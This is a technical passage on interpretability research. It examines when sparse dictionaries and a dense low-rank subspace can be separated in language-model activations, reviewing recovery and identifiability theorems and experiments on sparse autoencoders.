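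These failures involve new non-zero positions in S, but others can occur even when the analyst knows the right positions. Let Ω be the set of codes that are zero wherever S is zero, and let T be the tangent space at L, as in the previous section. Mardani and colleagues prove that, given T and Ω, the split is unique exactly when two conditions hold. T must share no non-zero matrix with the set of products DH for H in Ω, and D must not send any non-zero H in Ω to zero. In the standard problem, D is the identity matrix, which always meets the second condition. In the example, d₃ = 0.6d₁ − 0.8d₂, so the second condition fails if d₁, d₂ and d₃ are all active on one token, because that token then has infinitely many codes on those three atoms.

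### Conditions for exact recovery

The theorem of Rambhatla and colleagues uses four measures of how easily the parts can be confused. Their letters differ from these, which avoid a clash with the previous section:

- ν is the cosine of the smallest angle between T and the matrices DH with H in Ω. It is 1 when the two spaces share a non-zero matrix.
- γ_U is the largest squared cosine between an atom and the dense subspace.
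- γ_V is the largest squared length of a row of V, where L = UΣV'. It is r/n when L is spread evenly over the tokens, and 1 when a single token accounts for one of its dimensions.
- η is the largest absolute entry of D'UV'.

The dictionary must also satisfy what they call the generalised frame property. For every code v in some set, there must be positive constants α₁ and α₂ such that

α₁‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ α₂‖v‖²

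If the atoms of D are linearly independent, this property holds for all codes. An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, so it sends some non-zero codes to zero, and the property can hold only for a restricted set of codes. The theorem uses codes with at most k non-zeros and sets α₁ = 1 − δ and α₂ = 1 + δ, which gives the restricted isometry property of order k. Any k atoms are then nearly perpendicular, and δ measures how far they are from perpendicular.

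For an overcomplete D, suppose that S has s non-zeros in total and at most k in any column, and that m exceeds a constant times k log m. The program then recovers L and S exactly if

s ≤ (1 − ν)²n/(2r)

γ_U ≤ ((1 − ν)² − 2sγ_V) / (2(k + sγ_V))

and λ lies between these two values:

λ_min = η(1 + C)/(1 − C)

λ_max = (√α₁(1 − ν) − ν√(rα₂))/√s

Here C grows with k, δ, γ_U and sγ_V. It must be below 1, and the interval must not be empty. The statement is deterministic and doesn't depend on the sizes of the non-zero entries. The proof constructs a dual certificate, as in the standard problem, but D'Q instead of Q must match the signs of S.

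In the three-dimensional example, d₄ has a squared cosine of 0.64 with the dense direction. The second condition requires γ_U to be below 1/(2k), which is at most 0.5, so it correctly excludes the example.

The earlier theorem of Mardani and colleagues assumes that D has perpendicular rows of length one and that S has at most k non-zeros in every row and every column. The first assumption is not very restrictive, because if the rows of D are linearly independent, multiplying X by a suitable square matrix makes them perpendicular and of length one without changing S. This multiplication also changes the angles between the atoms and the dense subspace, so the theorem's other conditions must hold for the new angles. The limit on the rows of S is more restrictive, and Rambhatla and colleagues remove it.

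### What the limits mean for activations

The introduction to the later paper gives the permitted number of non-zeros in S as order n/r in total, and the theorem gives the same order with a constant. Since (1 − ν)² is at most 1, S can have at most n/(2r) non-zeros over n tokens, an average of 1/(2r) per token.

Sparse autoencoder codes typically have tens of non-zeros per token, and the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 active features per sample. The table compares that number with the theorem's limit. Its last column gives the limit on how often any one atom can be active.

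| Rank of dense part | Average non-zeros allowed per token | Factor by which 20 per token exceeds this | Largest share of tokens on which one atom can be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 400 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 4,000 | 0.8% |

The guarantee does not cover the codes of sparse autoencoders, because even with a single dense direction it requires at least half the tokens to have no active atom.

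The last column follows from the interval for λ. If an atom is active on a share p of the tokens and L is spread evenly over them, ν is at least √p. But λ_max is positive only if ν is below 1/(1 + √r), even in the best case of α₁ = α₂. This limit would remain even if a new theorem allowed a larger total. At rank 10, the limit excludes any atom active on 10 percent of tokens, the usual threshold for a dense latent.

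The requirement that C be below 1 is also hard to meet, because it means α₂/α₁ must be below 1 + 1/k, which is 1.05 for k = 20. The ratio is already about 1.4 for 20 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, and the restricted isometry property depends on the worst set of 20 atoms in the dictionary. The theorem therefore requires a dictionary whose atoms are much closer to perpendicular than random ones, even if most tokens have no active atoms.

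The older theorem doesn't help either. Its limit on the total is looser when the atoms are nearly perpendicular, because it multiplies sγ_V by the largest cosine between two atoms or by γ_U. But if that largest cosine is 0.1, k can still be at most 7. The limit on rows is even stricter. If every token has k active atoms and no atom is active on more than k tokens, there can't be more tokens than atoms, and Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens.

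A better proof couldn't raise the total much using a limit on s alone, as the block example from the previous section shows when groups of tokens replace blocks of rows. If each dense direction is present in only one of r equal groups, and one atom is active throughout one group and nowhere else, S has only n/r non-zeros but DS lies in T. This could happen in practice if the groups were documents and the atom represented a document's topic. However, the condition ν < 1 already excludes this case, so a theorem that also uses ν might permit many more non-zeros.

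Placing the non-zeros at random should help too, as it does when D is the identity. Rambhatla, Li and Haupt (2019), in *A Dictionary Based Generalization of Robust PCA*, conjecture that a randomised analysis would improve their limit. Mardani and colleagues have a result of this kind for the case where there are as many tokens as atoms and D is built from randomly chosen rows of an orthogonal matrix. With 2,304 dimensions and 18,432 atoms, their formula gives at most about 0.08 non-zeros per token if all the unspecified constants are set to 1. *Compressive Principal Component Pursuit* (2012) allows a constant fraction of non-zeros in random positions, but its measurements act on the whole sum L + S, and S is sparse in its own entries, so the result doesn't transfer to a dictionary that acts on S alone.

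### Multiplying by the pseudo-inverse

If D has fewer atoms than dimensions, a shortcut seems available. The pseudo-inverse D⁺ of a dictionary with linearly independent atoms satisfies D⁺D = I, so multiplying the data by it gives

D⁺X = D⁺L + S

This has the form of the standard problem, but D⁺L can have full rank even when the rank of L is low compared with m. D⁺L has only q rows, so its rank is at most the smaller of q and r. If D has 5 atoms and L has rank 10, D⁺L will usually have rank 5, the highest possible for a matrix with 5 rows. Principal component pursuit then has no low-rank structure to use.

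The multiplication also discards useful data. The part of X perpendicular to all the atoms contains no contribution from DS, so it depends only on L. If enough dimensions remain outside the span of the atoms, this part determines the row space of L exactly. The original program can use that information even when q is smaller than r.

Rambhatla and colleagues compared the two approaches on synthetic 100-by-100 matrices, using dictionaries of 5 and 50 atoms. The pseudo-inverse method succeeded only when the rank r was less than q, while the direct program also succeeded at higher ranks. They then tested both on an image of farmland with 200 wavelength bands, where the targets were stone-steel towers in 93 of the 21,025 pixels. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a method ranks a random target pixel above a random other pixel. Over seven choices of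 dictionary, the direct program averaged 0.991 and the pseudo-inverse method 0.959. The gap was largest with 15 atoms sampled from the target pixels, where the direct program scored 0.998 and the pseudo-inverse method 0.900. The pseudo-inverse method did better with one of the other dictionaries.

The shortcut fails for a different reason when the dictionary is overcomplete, which is the case that matters for sparse autoencoders. D⁺D is then no longer the identity, so the second term becomes D⁺DS, which is generally not sparse. Mardani and colleagues tried the shortcut with twice as many atoms as dimensions and found it performed very poorly.

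### Recovery in simulations

Simulations show that the program works far beyond the proven limits. Rambhatla and colleagues varied the rank of L and the number of non-zeros in S for 100-by-100 matrices, with random dictionaries of 5 and 150 atoms. The non-zeros were +1 or −1 at random positions. They ran 10 trials for each combination and counted a part as recovered if its relative error was at most 2 percent.

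For both dictionaries, recovery succeeded when the rank and the number of non-zeros were low, and the highest recoverable rank fell as the number of non-zeros rose. The boundary between success and failure had the shape the theorem predicts, but the parameters of the predicted curve were adjusted by hand to fit, so the match doesn't test the theorem's constants. Recovery also succeeded far beyond the theorem's limit on s. Each trial kept the best result from 100 values of λ, which an analyst couldn't identify without knowing the true answer.

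Mardani and colleagues report figures that can be compared directly with the limit. They used 210 atoms, 420 columns, a dense part of rank 10 and a code with 4,410 non-zeros, or 10.5 per column, and then reduced the number of dimensions. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Dimensions | Atoms per dimension | Estimated rank | Estimated non-zeros | Relative error of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
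| 210 | 1 | 10 | 4,419 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 105 | 2 | 10 | 4,407 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 70 | 3 | 10 | 9,365 | 0.078 |
| 42 | 5 | 14 | 14,690 | 0.63 |

With two atoms per dimension, the program recovered the code almost perfectly. For the same sizes and rank, the later theorem permits at most 21 non-zeros in the whole matrix, so the program worked with at least 210 times as many. In another run with 105 dimensions, recovery was exact at rank 25 with about 2.7 non-zeros per column.

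Given these results, the program could plausibly separate a dense subspace from codes with tens of non-zeros if the analyst knew the dictionary. Twenty active atoms are less than 1 percent of 2,304 dimensions, compared with 10 percent in the successful run. But in the table, accuracy falls quickly as the dictionary grows relative to the number of dimensions, and neither group tested more than five atoms per dimension. The synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, with 32 atoms per dimension and 20 active atoms in 100 dimensions, are much closer to the run that failed.

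## Can the dictionary and the dense subspace be learned together?

A sparse autoencoder has to learn the dictionary D along with the code S, and if it has a dense path, it must also learn U and V. Several theorems give conditions under which data without a dense part determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its atoms. Most of these theorems require each atom to be absent from some tokens, but a dense direction is present in almost all of them.

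### Dictionary learning without a dense part

Hillar and Sommer assume the spark condition, which says that no two different codes with at most k non-zeros produce the same activation. It holds exactly when any 2k atoms are linearly independent. The rest of their proof is mostly a counting argument. Let N be the number of ways to choose k of the q atoms, and suppose that the data contain kN tokens for each choice, any k of them linearly independent. A competing dictionary of the same size also has only N choices, so for each true choice, at least k of its tokens must share a choice in the competing dictionary. Those k tokens span a k-dimensional subspace, so both choices of atoms must span that same subspace. A combinatorial lemma then shows that the subspaces can all match only if the atoms match.

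When the coefficients are random, k + 1 tokens for each choice of k active atoms are enough. But with 18,432 atoms and k = 20, the total is still about 10⁶⁸ tokens.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) requires far fewer choices to occur. If the atoms are arranged in a circle, for example, it is enough that every run of k neighbours occurs. There are only q such runs, though each must occur on more than (k − 1)N tokens. The result also allows for noise, with errors in the atoms at most proportional to the noise, and for a learned dictionary that is slightly too large. In the circular arrangement, each surplus atom removes the guarantee for k − 1 of the true ones.

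The number of tokens required becomes realistic when there are no more atoms than dimensions. For that case, Cohen and Gillis (*Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, 2018) prove that on the order of q³/(q − k)² tokens are enough to determine the dictionary, where q is the number of atoms and k is the number active per token. For 2,304 atoms with 20 active, this is about 2,300 times an unspecified constant. The tokens must be well spread over q subspaces, each spanned by all the atoms but one. With three atoms, two of them active per token, these subspaces are planes. Nine tokens split 3, 3 and 3 among the planes can fit two different dictionaries, while a split of 4, 3 and 2 can fit only one. The ambiguous arrangement is a counterexample to an earlier published theorem, although randomly placed tokens would almost never produce it.

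None of these results shows whether training would find the right dictionary. Schnass (2013) comes closer in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, which studies when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity. K-SVD, a widely used dictionary-learning algorithm, is designed to minimise this error. Schnass's theorems assume that each token's coefficients are a decreasing sequence, fixed in the simpler version and random in the more general one, assigned to the atoms in random order with random signs. The atoms must also form a tight frame, meaning that together they cover all directions equally.

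The decrease in the coefficients matters because if two perpendicular atoms are active with equal strength and the fit may use only one atom per token, tilting one atom towards the other lowers the error, so the true dictionary is not a local minimum. With finite data, the required number of tokens grows roughly as q³m. Ignoring constants, this is more than 10¹⁶ tokens for 18,432 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. Even with that many tokens, training could end in a different local minimum.

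### Results for sparse autoencoders

Recent papers apply this kind of analysis to sparse autoencoders, with mostly discouraging results. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where features are so rare that an input has at most one active feature on average. It approximates the training loss by the error on inputs with exactly one active feature. This approximate loss is zero whenever the autoencoder reconstructs each feature on its own, even if it has to combine several latents to do so. When there are more latents than features, many solutions reach zero loss, and some contain none of the true features.

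*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion in the limit of extreme sparsity. The true features are the unique optimum if there are as many latents as features and no two features have a positive inner product. The second condition is very restrictive, since at most 2m vectors in m dimensions can satisfy it.

Learning the right dictionary doesn't guarantee the right codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. It also proves that two autoencoders with low error must nearly agree on both atoms and codes if their atoms are close to perpendicular within every pair of observed codes, and if the active sets and coefficients vary enough.

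Nelson and colleagues tested this on 768-dimensional data with 4,096 planted atoms and compared the atoms from independent training runs. After matching, the average absolute cosine was 0.61 for TopK, 0.94 for a version that allows negative coefficients, and 0.999 after they added a penalty on overlapping atoms and a five-step encoder. TopK was at a disadvantage because the planted coefficients had both signs. On activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, the figures were 0.81, 0.87 and 0.80, so the near-perfect agreement was limited to the synthetic data. They suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle. Their synthetic data had no dense part, so the experiment could not show whether a dense part would also reduce the agreement.

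Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend the uniqueness claim to dictionaries of other sizes. They assume that each activation combines at most K atoms from a dictionary, and that every set of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied coefficients. Under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least 2K atoms. In two text-embedding models, about 70 percent of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger autoencoders, which had up to 131,072 latents. This suggests that many learned atoms reflect something stable in the data, although a systematic error would also persist across sizes.

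### Which assumption a dense part breaks

We can treat the dense directions as r extra atoms that are active on every token. The table shows how one such atom conflicts with the conditions of these theorems.

| Source | Condition on the codes | Effect of an always-on atom |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | Every set of k atoms occurs | Sets without the always-on atom never occur |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | The sets containing a given atom have only that atom in common | They also have the always-on atom in common |
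| Cohen and Gillis | For each atom, enough tokens lack it | No token lacks the always-on atom |
| Schnass | Each atom is equally likely to have any place in the order of coefficients | The always-on atom never has a zero coefficient |
| Nelson and colleagues | Some pairs of tokens have no active atom in common | Every pair has the always-on atom in common |
| Peng and colleagues | Every set of K atoms occurs, with varied coefficients | Sets without the always-on atom never occur |

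Tang and colleagues' analysis also fails when a feature is always on. No input then has a sparse feature as its only active one, so the approximate loss does not depend on any of the sparse features.

Peng and colleagues extend part of their theory to hierarchies, where a parent feature is active whenever its child is. An always-active atom is formally a parent of every other atom, so this extension might cover a single dense direction. But two or more dense directions would always be active together, and Peng and colleagues note that nothing can separate such features.

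All these conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so their failure alone doesn't prove that the atoms are ambiguous. A direct calculation does.

### Atoms are determined only up to a shift

The first section showed that every atom can shift by a vector in the dense subspace if the dense coefficients compensate. For one activation x = Uv + Ds, where v holds the r dense coefficients and s is the sparse code, the shift replaces D with D + UC and v with v − Cs, for any r-by-q matrix C.

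Over all tokens, the new dense part U(V' − CS) still has rank at most r, because V' − CS has r rows. The sparse code S is unchanged. Reconstruction error, the rank bound and sparsity are therefore the same for every C, so they can't be used to identify the true atoms. With r = 24 and 18,432 atoms, C has 442,368 free entries.

The shifts can be large. If we add a perpendicular unit vector from the dense subspace to a unit-length atom, the cosine between the old and new atoms is 0.71. Larger shifts can turn every atom into a near copy of a dense direction while still fitting the data exactly.

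An l1 penalty on the code selects one of these shifts, but generally not the true one. Sparse autoencoders usually keep their atoms at length one, so if a shift shortens an atom, rescaling it to length one makes its code entries smaller and lowers the penalty. If the dense coefficients are not penalized, the l1 penalty is smallest when the shifts remove each atom's entire component in the dense subspace. TopK does not favor any of the shifts, since it limits only the number of active atoms.

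### Projecting out the dense subspace

Suppose first that the dense subspace is known and that the columns of U are perpendicular and of length one. The matrix P = I − UU' removes the component of a vector in the dense subspace. Since PU = 0,

PX = PDS

This is an ordinary dictionary-learning problem with the same codes, in a space of m − r dimensions. The dictionary is now PD, so the uniqueness theorems apply if PD and S meet their conditions. For PD, the spark condition means that no combination of 2k or fewer atoms with nonzero coefficients lies in the dense subspace. Random atoms satisfy this with probability one if 2k + r ≤ m. With k = 20 and r = 24, 2k + r is only 64. But the three-dimensional example from the first section fails the spark condition, because d₄ becomes parallel to d₁ after projection.

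In principle, the data also determine the dense subspace, by a small extension of Hillar and Sommer's argument. The extension assumes that PD satisfies the spark condition, that q is at least 2k, and that each set of k atoms occurs on more than (r + k − 1)N tokens, any r + k of which are linearly independent. It considers a competing split with the same r, q and k.

1. The tokens with a given set of active atoms lie in the subspace spanned by U and those atoms, which has dimension r + k. At least r + k of these tokens must share a competing set, so the competing dense directions and atoms span the same subspace.
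2. Take two sets of atoms with no atom in common. By the spark condition, their subspaces intersect only in the true dense subspace. The competing dense subspace lies in both and also has dimension r, so the two dense subspaces are equal.
3. After projection, every subspace spanned by k true atoms equals one spanned by k competing atoms. Hillar and Sommer's lemma then matches the projected atoms, and the spark condition matches the codes.

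Exact data of this kind therefore determine the dense subspace, the sparse codes and the part of each atom outside the dense subspace, but not the part inside it. The required number of tokens is as unrealistic as in the original theorem, and the argument does not cover noise or training.

### Restoring the missing component

An assumption about the dense coefficients can supply this last part. Suppose that they have zero correlation with the sparse codes and that the covariance matrix of the codes is invertible. After a shift by C, the covariance between the dense coefficients and the codes becomes

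Cov(v − Cs, s) = Cov(v, s) − C Cov(s) = −C Cov(s)

This is zero only if C = 0, so only the true atoms leave the dense coefficients uncorrelated with the codes.

The calculation also suggests a practical correction. After learning PD and the codes, an analyst can measure each activation's coordinates in the dense subspace, U'x = v + U'Ds. A linear regression of these coordinates on the codes, with an intercept, has the slope

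U'D + Cov(v, s) Cov(s)⁻¹

If the correlation is zero, the slope equals the missing part, U'D. Multiplying the slope by U and adding PD then gives the full dictionary.

For an atom that fires with weight 1, independently of the others, the regression estimates the missing component as the average activation in the dense subspace when the atom fires minus the average when it doesn't. The earlier atom d₄ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) has a missing component of 0.8. In a dictionary where no other atom becomes parallel to d₄ after projection, the estimate is correct if the dense coefficient has the same average whether or not d₄ fires. But if the dense coefficient averages 2 lower when d₄ fires, the estimate is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the cosine between the estimated and true atoms is −0.45. This could easily happen in a language model, where a dense coefficient might follow position in the text while a feature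 fires mainly near the beginning.

Even without correlation, rare atoms need a lot of data. Suppose the dense coefficients have a standard deviation of 10 in each of 24 directions, and the atom fires with weight 1 on 0.1 percent of tokens. With one million tokens and exact codes, the regression's standard error is about 0.32 per direction. The error for the whole missing component is about 1.5, which is larger than the atom's length. With 500 million tokens, the error for the whole component falls to about 0.07.

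### What a linear dense path does to the atoms

Autoencoders with a dense path don't have access to v. A linear path computes UWx, where W is an r-by-m matrix that reads the dense coefficients from the activation, and the sparse part then adds D̂s, where D̂ is the learned dictionary. Suppose that the path has found the true dense subspace, that the encoder produces the true codes, and that reconstruction is exact. Then, on every token,

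Uv + Ds = UW(Uv + Ds) + D̂s

If no fixed linear relation holds among the dense coefficients and codes on all tokens, the terms in v and the terms in s must match separately. This gives

WU = I and D̂ = (I − UW)D

The first equation makes UW a projection onto the dense subspace, and the second shows that the learned atoms are the true atoms minus their projections under UW. This is the shift with C = −WD, so the linear path has removed some of the freedom but has not reached C = 0. If the atoms span all m dimensions, as those of an overcomplete dictionary normally do, it can't reach C = 0, because D̂ = D would require UW = 0, which contradicts the first equation. In that case, a linear path that captures the dense part exactly must distort at least some atoms.

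The equation WU = I still allows many projections. If the columns of U are orthonormal, W = U' has the smallest sum of squared entries, so weight decay on W favours it. An l1 penalty with unit-length atoms favours it too. With W = U', the projection is orthogonal, and the cosine between a true atom and its learned version is √(1 − h), where h is the share of the atom's squared length in the dense subspace. For a random atom, h averages r/m, so the cosine is about √(1 − r/m).

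| Atom | Share of squared length in the dense subspace | Cosine between true and learned atom |
|---|---|---|
| Random, r = 24, m = 2,304 | 0.010 | 0.995 |
| Random, r = 24, m = 768 | 0.031 | 0.984 |
| Random, r = 500, m = 2,304 | 0.217 | 0.885 |
| Half its squared length in the dense subspace | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| d₄ in the three-dimensional example | 0.640 | 0.600 |

The loss is negligible for random atoms and a small dense subspace, but serious for atoms that lie largely in that subspace. The loss also changes the angles between atoms. For example, if two atoms have the same component outside the dense subspace and opposite components inside it, all of equal length, the original atoms are perpendicular but their learned versions are identical. This violates the spark condition for PD.

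Comparing training runs would not reveal this error, because every run that finds the orthogonal projection loses the same components. Checking the codes would not reveal it either, since the calculation assumes that they are exactly right. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* similarly finds that recovering a feature's direction does not in general imply recovering when it is active, or vice versa. But if the codes are correct, an analyst can use the regression from the previous subsection after training. Regressing Wx on the codes and adding U times the slope to D̂ restores the true atoms if the dense coefficients and codes are uncorrelated.

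### Finding the dense subspace with principal component analysis

The obvious way to estimate U is principal component analysis, which finds the r directions in which the activations vary most. This works well when the dense part has much more variance than anything else, but it uses only the covariance matrix, so it can't distinguish directions that are active on every token from directions that are active on only some.

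If an atom fires on a share p of tokens with constant strength a, its coefficient has variance a²p(1 − p). With p = 0.4 and a = 5, the variance is 25 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 6. Suppose the activations have 768 dimensions and the other atoms add a variance of about 1 per dimension, as 4,096 random atoms would if each fired at strength 5 on 0.76 percent of tokens, or about 31 atoms per token. The total variance along the frequent atom is then about 7. By a standard result on random matrices, the variance from the other atoms should range only from about 0.3 to 2.1 across directions. The frequent atom would therefore stand out as a leading component, even though it's absent from 60 percent of tokens.

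Mistaking the atom for a dense direction and projecting it out deletes a feature that the sparse part should have learned. If r is fixed, it also leaves a true dense direction with less variance in the data. The same mistake can happen with an atom that fires on fewer than 40 percent of tokens. At the same strength, an atom that fires on 10 percent of tokens has a variance of 2.25, but one that fires on 1 percent has a variance of only 0.25 and won't be mistaken for a dense direction.

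Principal components can also mix dense directions with dictionary atoms. Suppose a dense direction and a frequent atom each have variance 6, on top of an even background, and the cosine between them is 0.1. The first component then points halfway between them, about 42 degrees from each. Taking the first two components captures the dense direction but also removes the atom.

Training the dense path can lead to the same mistake. An atom that fires on 40 percent of tokens adds 0.4 to the average number of active latents per token, and moving it into the dense path removes that 0.4. When the path has spare rank, the training objective therefore favours absorbing frequent features, even if a better estimate of U is available.

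### Published guarantees for related problems

No published theorem appears to guarantee joint recovery of an overcomplete dictionary and a dense subspace with arbitrary coefficients. The closest results assume that part of the answer is known or that the coefficients have a particular distribution.

*BLISS* (Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) studies a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state plus a few active inputs. The data have the form AX' + BS, where A, B and the sparse inputs S are unknown. The paper proves that minimising the volume spanned by the columns of B recovers all three, up to the order and scale of the inputs, if the states and inputs are sufficiently spread out. The current states X correspond to the dense coefficients but are observed. This removes the shift ambiguity, because CS cannot be subtracted from known coefficients. The theorem also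 requires at least as many dimensions as inputs, which rules out superposition.

The semi-blind method of Rambhatla and Haupt uses one known dictionary and learns a second for the background, with sparse codes for both. It alternates between updating the second dictionary and updating all the codes. In a simulated audio recording without noise, it recovered the background speech with a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.3 decibels, compared with 26.1 for the best fixed dictionary. With noise, both reached about 17.1 decibels. Rambhatla and Haupt chose their settings using the true signals and acknowledge that the method may not reach the global optimum.

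Independent component analysis offers the most relevant guarantee. It assumes that the entries of the code are statistically independent and mostly not Gaussian. If the dense coefficients are Gaussian and independent of the code, then Uv is simply Gaussian noise with an unknown, low-rank covariance matrix. Fourth-order statistics can remove it. As *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) explains, the fourth cumulant is the fourth moment minus the value that a Gaussian with the same covariance would have. It is zero for Gaussian variables and adds up over independent ones. The fourth cumulant of the centred activations along a direction w is therefore

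Σᵢ κᵢ(w'dᵢ)⁴

where κᵢ is the fourth cumulant of the i-th code entry. The dense part has vanished without any projection, so the sum contains the full atoms, including their components in the dense subspace. Independence has removed the shift ambiguity, just as zero correlation did before.

*Provable ICA with Unknown Gaussian Noise* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2012) gives an efficient algorithm that recovers both the dictionary and the noise covariance when there are as many atoms as dimensions. Its theorem assumes that code entries have a smaller fourth moment than a Gaussian of the same variance. Rare features violate this condition. An entry that is either zero or a fixed value satisfies it only if it is non-zero on 21 to 79 percent of tokens.

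*Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition* (2013) covers dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, also with unknown Gaussian noise. It only requires that some cumulant of each code entry differ from a Gaussian's, so it can handle rare features. As *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) notes, recovering such a dictionary doesn't by itself recover the codes. Finding them would need a separate sparse solver.

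These assumptions may not hold for language models. Features in a hierarchy are not independent, and the dense coefficients may not be Gaussian. If the dense coefficients are independent but not Gaussian, the dense directions appear in the fourth cumulant as additional atoms, and the analyst would have to recognise them by how often they are active. The computation is also large, because the full table of fourth cumulants has about 28 trillion entries in 2,304 dimensions.

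## What does a purely sparse autoencoder do with a dense subspace?

A sparse autoencoder without a dense path has to reconstruct the dense subspace with the same latents it uses for everything else. Its latents can't take negative values, while the coefficient of a dense direction usually varies above and below its typical value.

### One signed coordinate becomes two latents

Suppose the coefficient of a dense direction u is 3, −2 and 0.5 on three tokens. A latent with the atom u can produce 3 and 0.5, but not −2. A second latent with the atom −u can produce −2, so the two latents have the codes (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0.5, 0). Two latents that point in opposite directions form an antipodal pair.

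It might seem that extra latents would help, for instance one reserved for a cluster of unusually large values. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that they don't. For one-dimensional data, unit-length atoms and an l1 penalty with weight λ, the best solution needs at most two latents, and their codes for a coefficient x are

s₊ = max(0, x − θ − λ/2)

s₋ = max(0, θ − x − λ/2)

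where θ is set by the bias. When λ is small, θ is the median of x. Reconstruction is then nearly perfect, so the penalty is proportional to the average distance between x and θ, which is smallest at the median. Each latent in the pair therefore fires on at most half the tokens. A single latent is enough if x has its lowest value on more than half the tokens, because the median is then that lowest value and no token lies below it.

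An antipodal pair doesn't prove that the underlying variable is signed. Suppose a feature is absent on 40 percent of tokens and its strength is spread evenly between 1 and 3 on the rest. Its median strength across all tokens is about 1.33, so one latent fires when the feature is stronger than that, and the opposite latent fires on the other half of the tokens, including all those where the feature is absent.

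The formulas also imply that both codes are too small by λ/2, so the reconstruction error along u has magnitude λ/2 and the sign of x − θ, except near the median. If x is Gaussian with a standard deviation much larger than λ, a linear function of the activation predicts 2/π, or 64 percent, of this error's variance. A predictable dense error can therefore remain even when the dictionary contains the dense direction. TopK doesn't shrink the codes in this way, but it leaves out small dense coefficients.

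### The cost in active latents

A dense subspace of dimension r needs about 2r latents, of which about r are active on each token. For r = 24, that is about 48 latents, a tiny part of a dictionary of 16,384, but the active ones are a large share of those allowed per token. If the autoencoder may use 50 per token, the dense subspace takes about 24 and leaves about 26 for all the sparse features.

Other arrangements don't avoid this problem. Three atoms at angles of 120 degrees cover a plane, and r + 1 atoms can cover r dimensions, but a typical vector still needs r of them at once. A very large dictionary could instead include an atom close to every direction in the subspace, so that a single atom approximates any vector. Dorrell shows that, with unlimited latents, the l1 objective favours one atom for every direction in which tokens lie. In 24 dimensions, however, a dictionary needs more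 than two billion atoms for every direction to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with one of them.

The autoencoder can use fewer active latents by ignoring small dense coefficients. Suppose the 24 coefficients are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and only those above a threshold τ in absolute value are represented by active latents. The table shows the consequences.

| τ/σ | Active latents per token | Share of tokens on which each latent fires | Dense variance reconstructed |
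|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.1 | 46% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 31% | 97% |
| 1.0 | 7.6 | 16% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 7% | 52% |

The dense subspace therefore takes up close to r active latents per token only when the dense coefficients are much larger than the smallest sparse coefficients that the autoencoder keeps. In the last row, every latent fires on less than 10 percent of tokens, the usual threshold for a dense latent, even though the subspace is present on every token. Counting dense latents can therefore miss a dense subspace with low variance.

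If codes can be negative, a sparse autoencoder needs r latents instead of 2r to represent a dense subspace, but each non-zero coefficient still takes up one active latent. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes keeping the code entries with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign, so that one latent can represent both directions of an axis. Nelson and colleagues note that this effectively doubles the capacity of a dictionary with the same number of parameters.

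### Rotations inside the subspace

The dense atoms can also be ambiguous up to rotation. If the dense coefficients v are independent zero-mean Gaussians with equal variances, Qv has the same distribution as v for every orthogonal matrix Q, so rotating the axes inside the subspace changes neither the reconstruction nor the average sparsity. Another training run could therefore return different axes, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the true dense directions without aligning with them. The shift ambiguity of the previous section instead affects the atoms of the sparse features.

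Under an l1 penalty, unequal variances remove this freedom to choose axes. For example, if two Gaussian coefficients have standard deviations 3 and 1, the average penalty is proportional to 3 + 1 = 4. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives both coefficients a variance of 5, and the penalty becomes proportional to 2√5, or about 4.47. The penalty therefore favours the principal components. If the coefficients aren't Gaussian, it can also favour other axes, in particular those along which most values are close to zero.

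If autoencoders trained in different ways keep learning the same dense latents, the subspace probably has preferred axes. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports such a case at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The two densest latents were always the same in autoencoders of different sizes. One was more active later in the text and fired on about 40 percent of tokens, while the other was more active earlier and fired on about 35 percent. Together they seem to cover one signed coordinate, the position in the text. The third densest latent, which marked the first position, also recurred. These observations came from manual inspection and concern only a few latents.

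### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the activations or from the training procedure. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, near the end of the model, using one billion tokens of web text. For each size, they identified the subspace spanned by the dense latents, set the activations' component in that subspace to zero, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of latents that weren't dense.

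At both sizes, removing the dense subspace left far fewer dense latents than in the original autoencoder or the control. Sun and colleagues describe the remaining number as virtually none, but show the result only as a plot of activation frequencies. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in the remaining activations. Sun and colleagues also found that the number of dense latents settled within about the first 100,000 training steps and did not fall with longer training.

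They then measured how often dense latents form antipodal pairs. For latent i, they computed

max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

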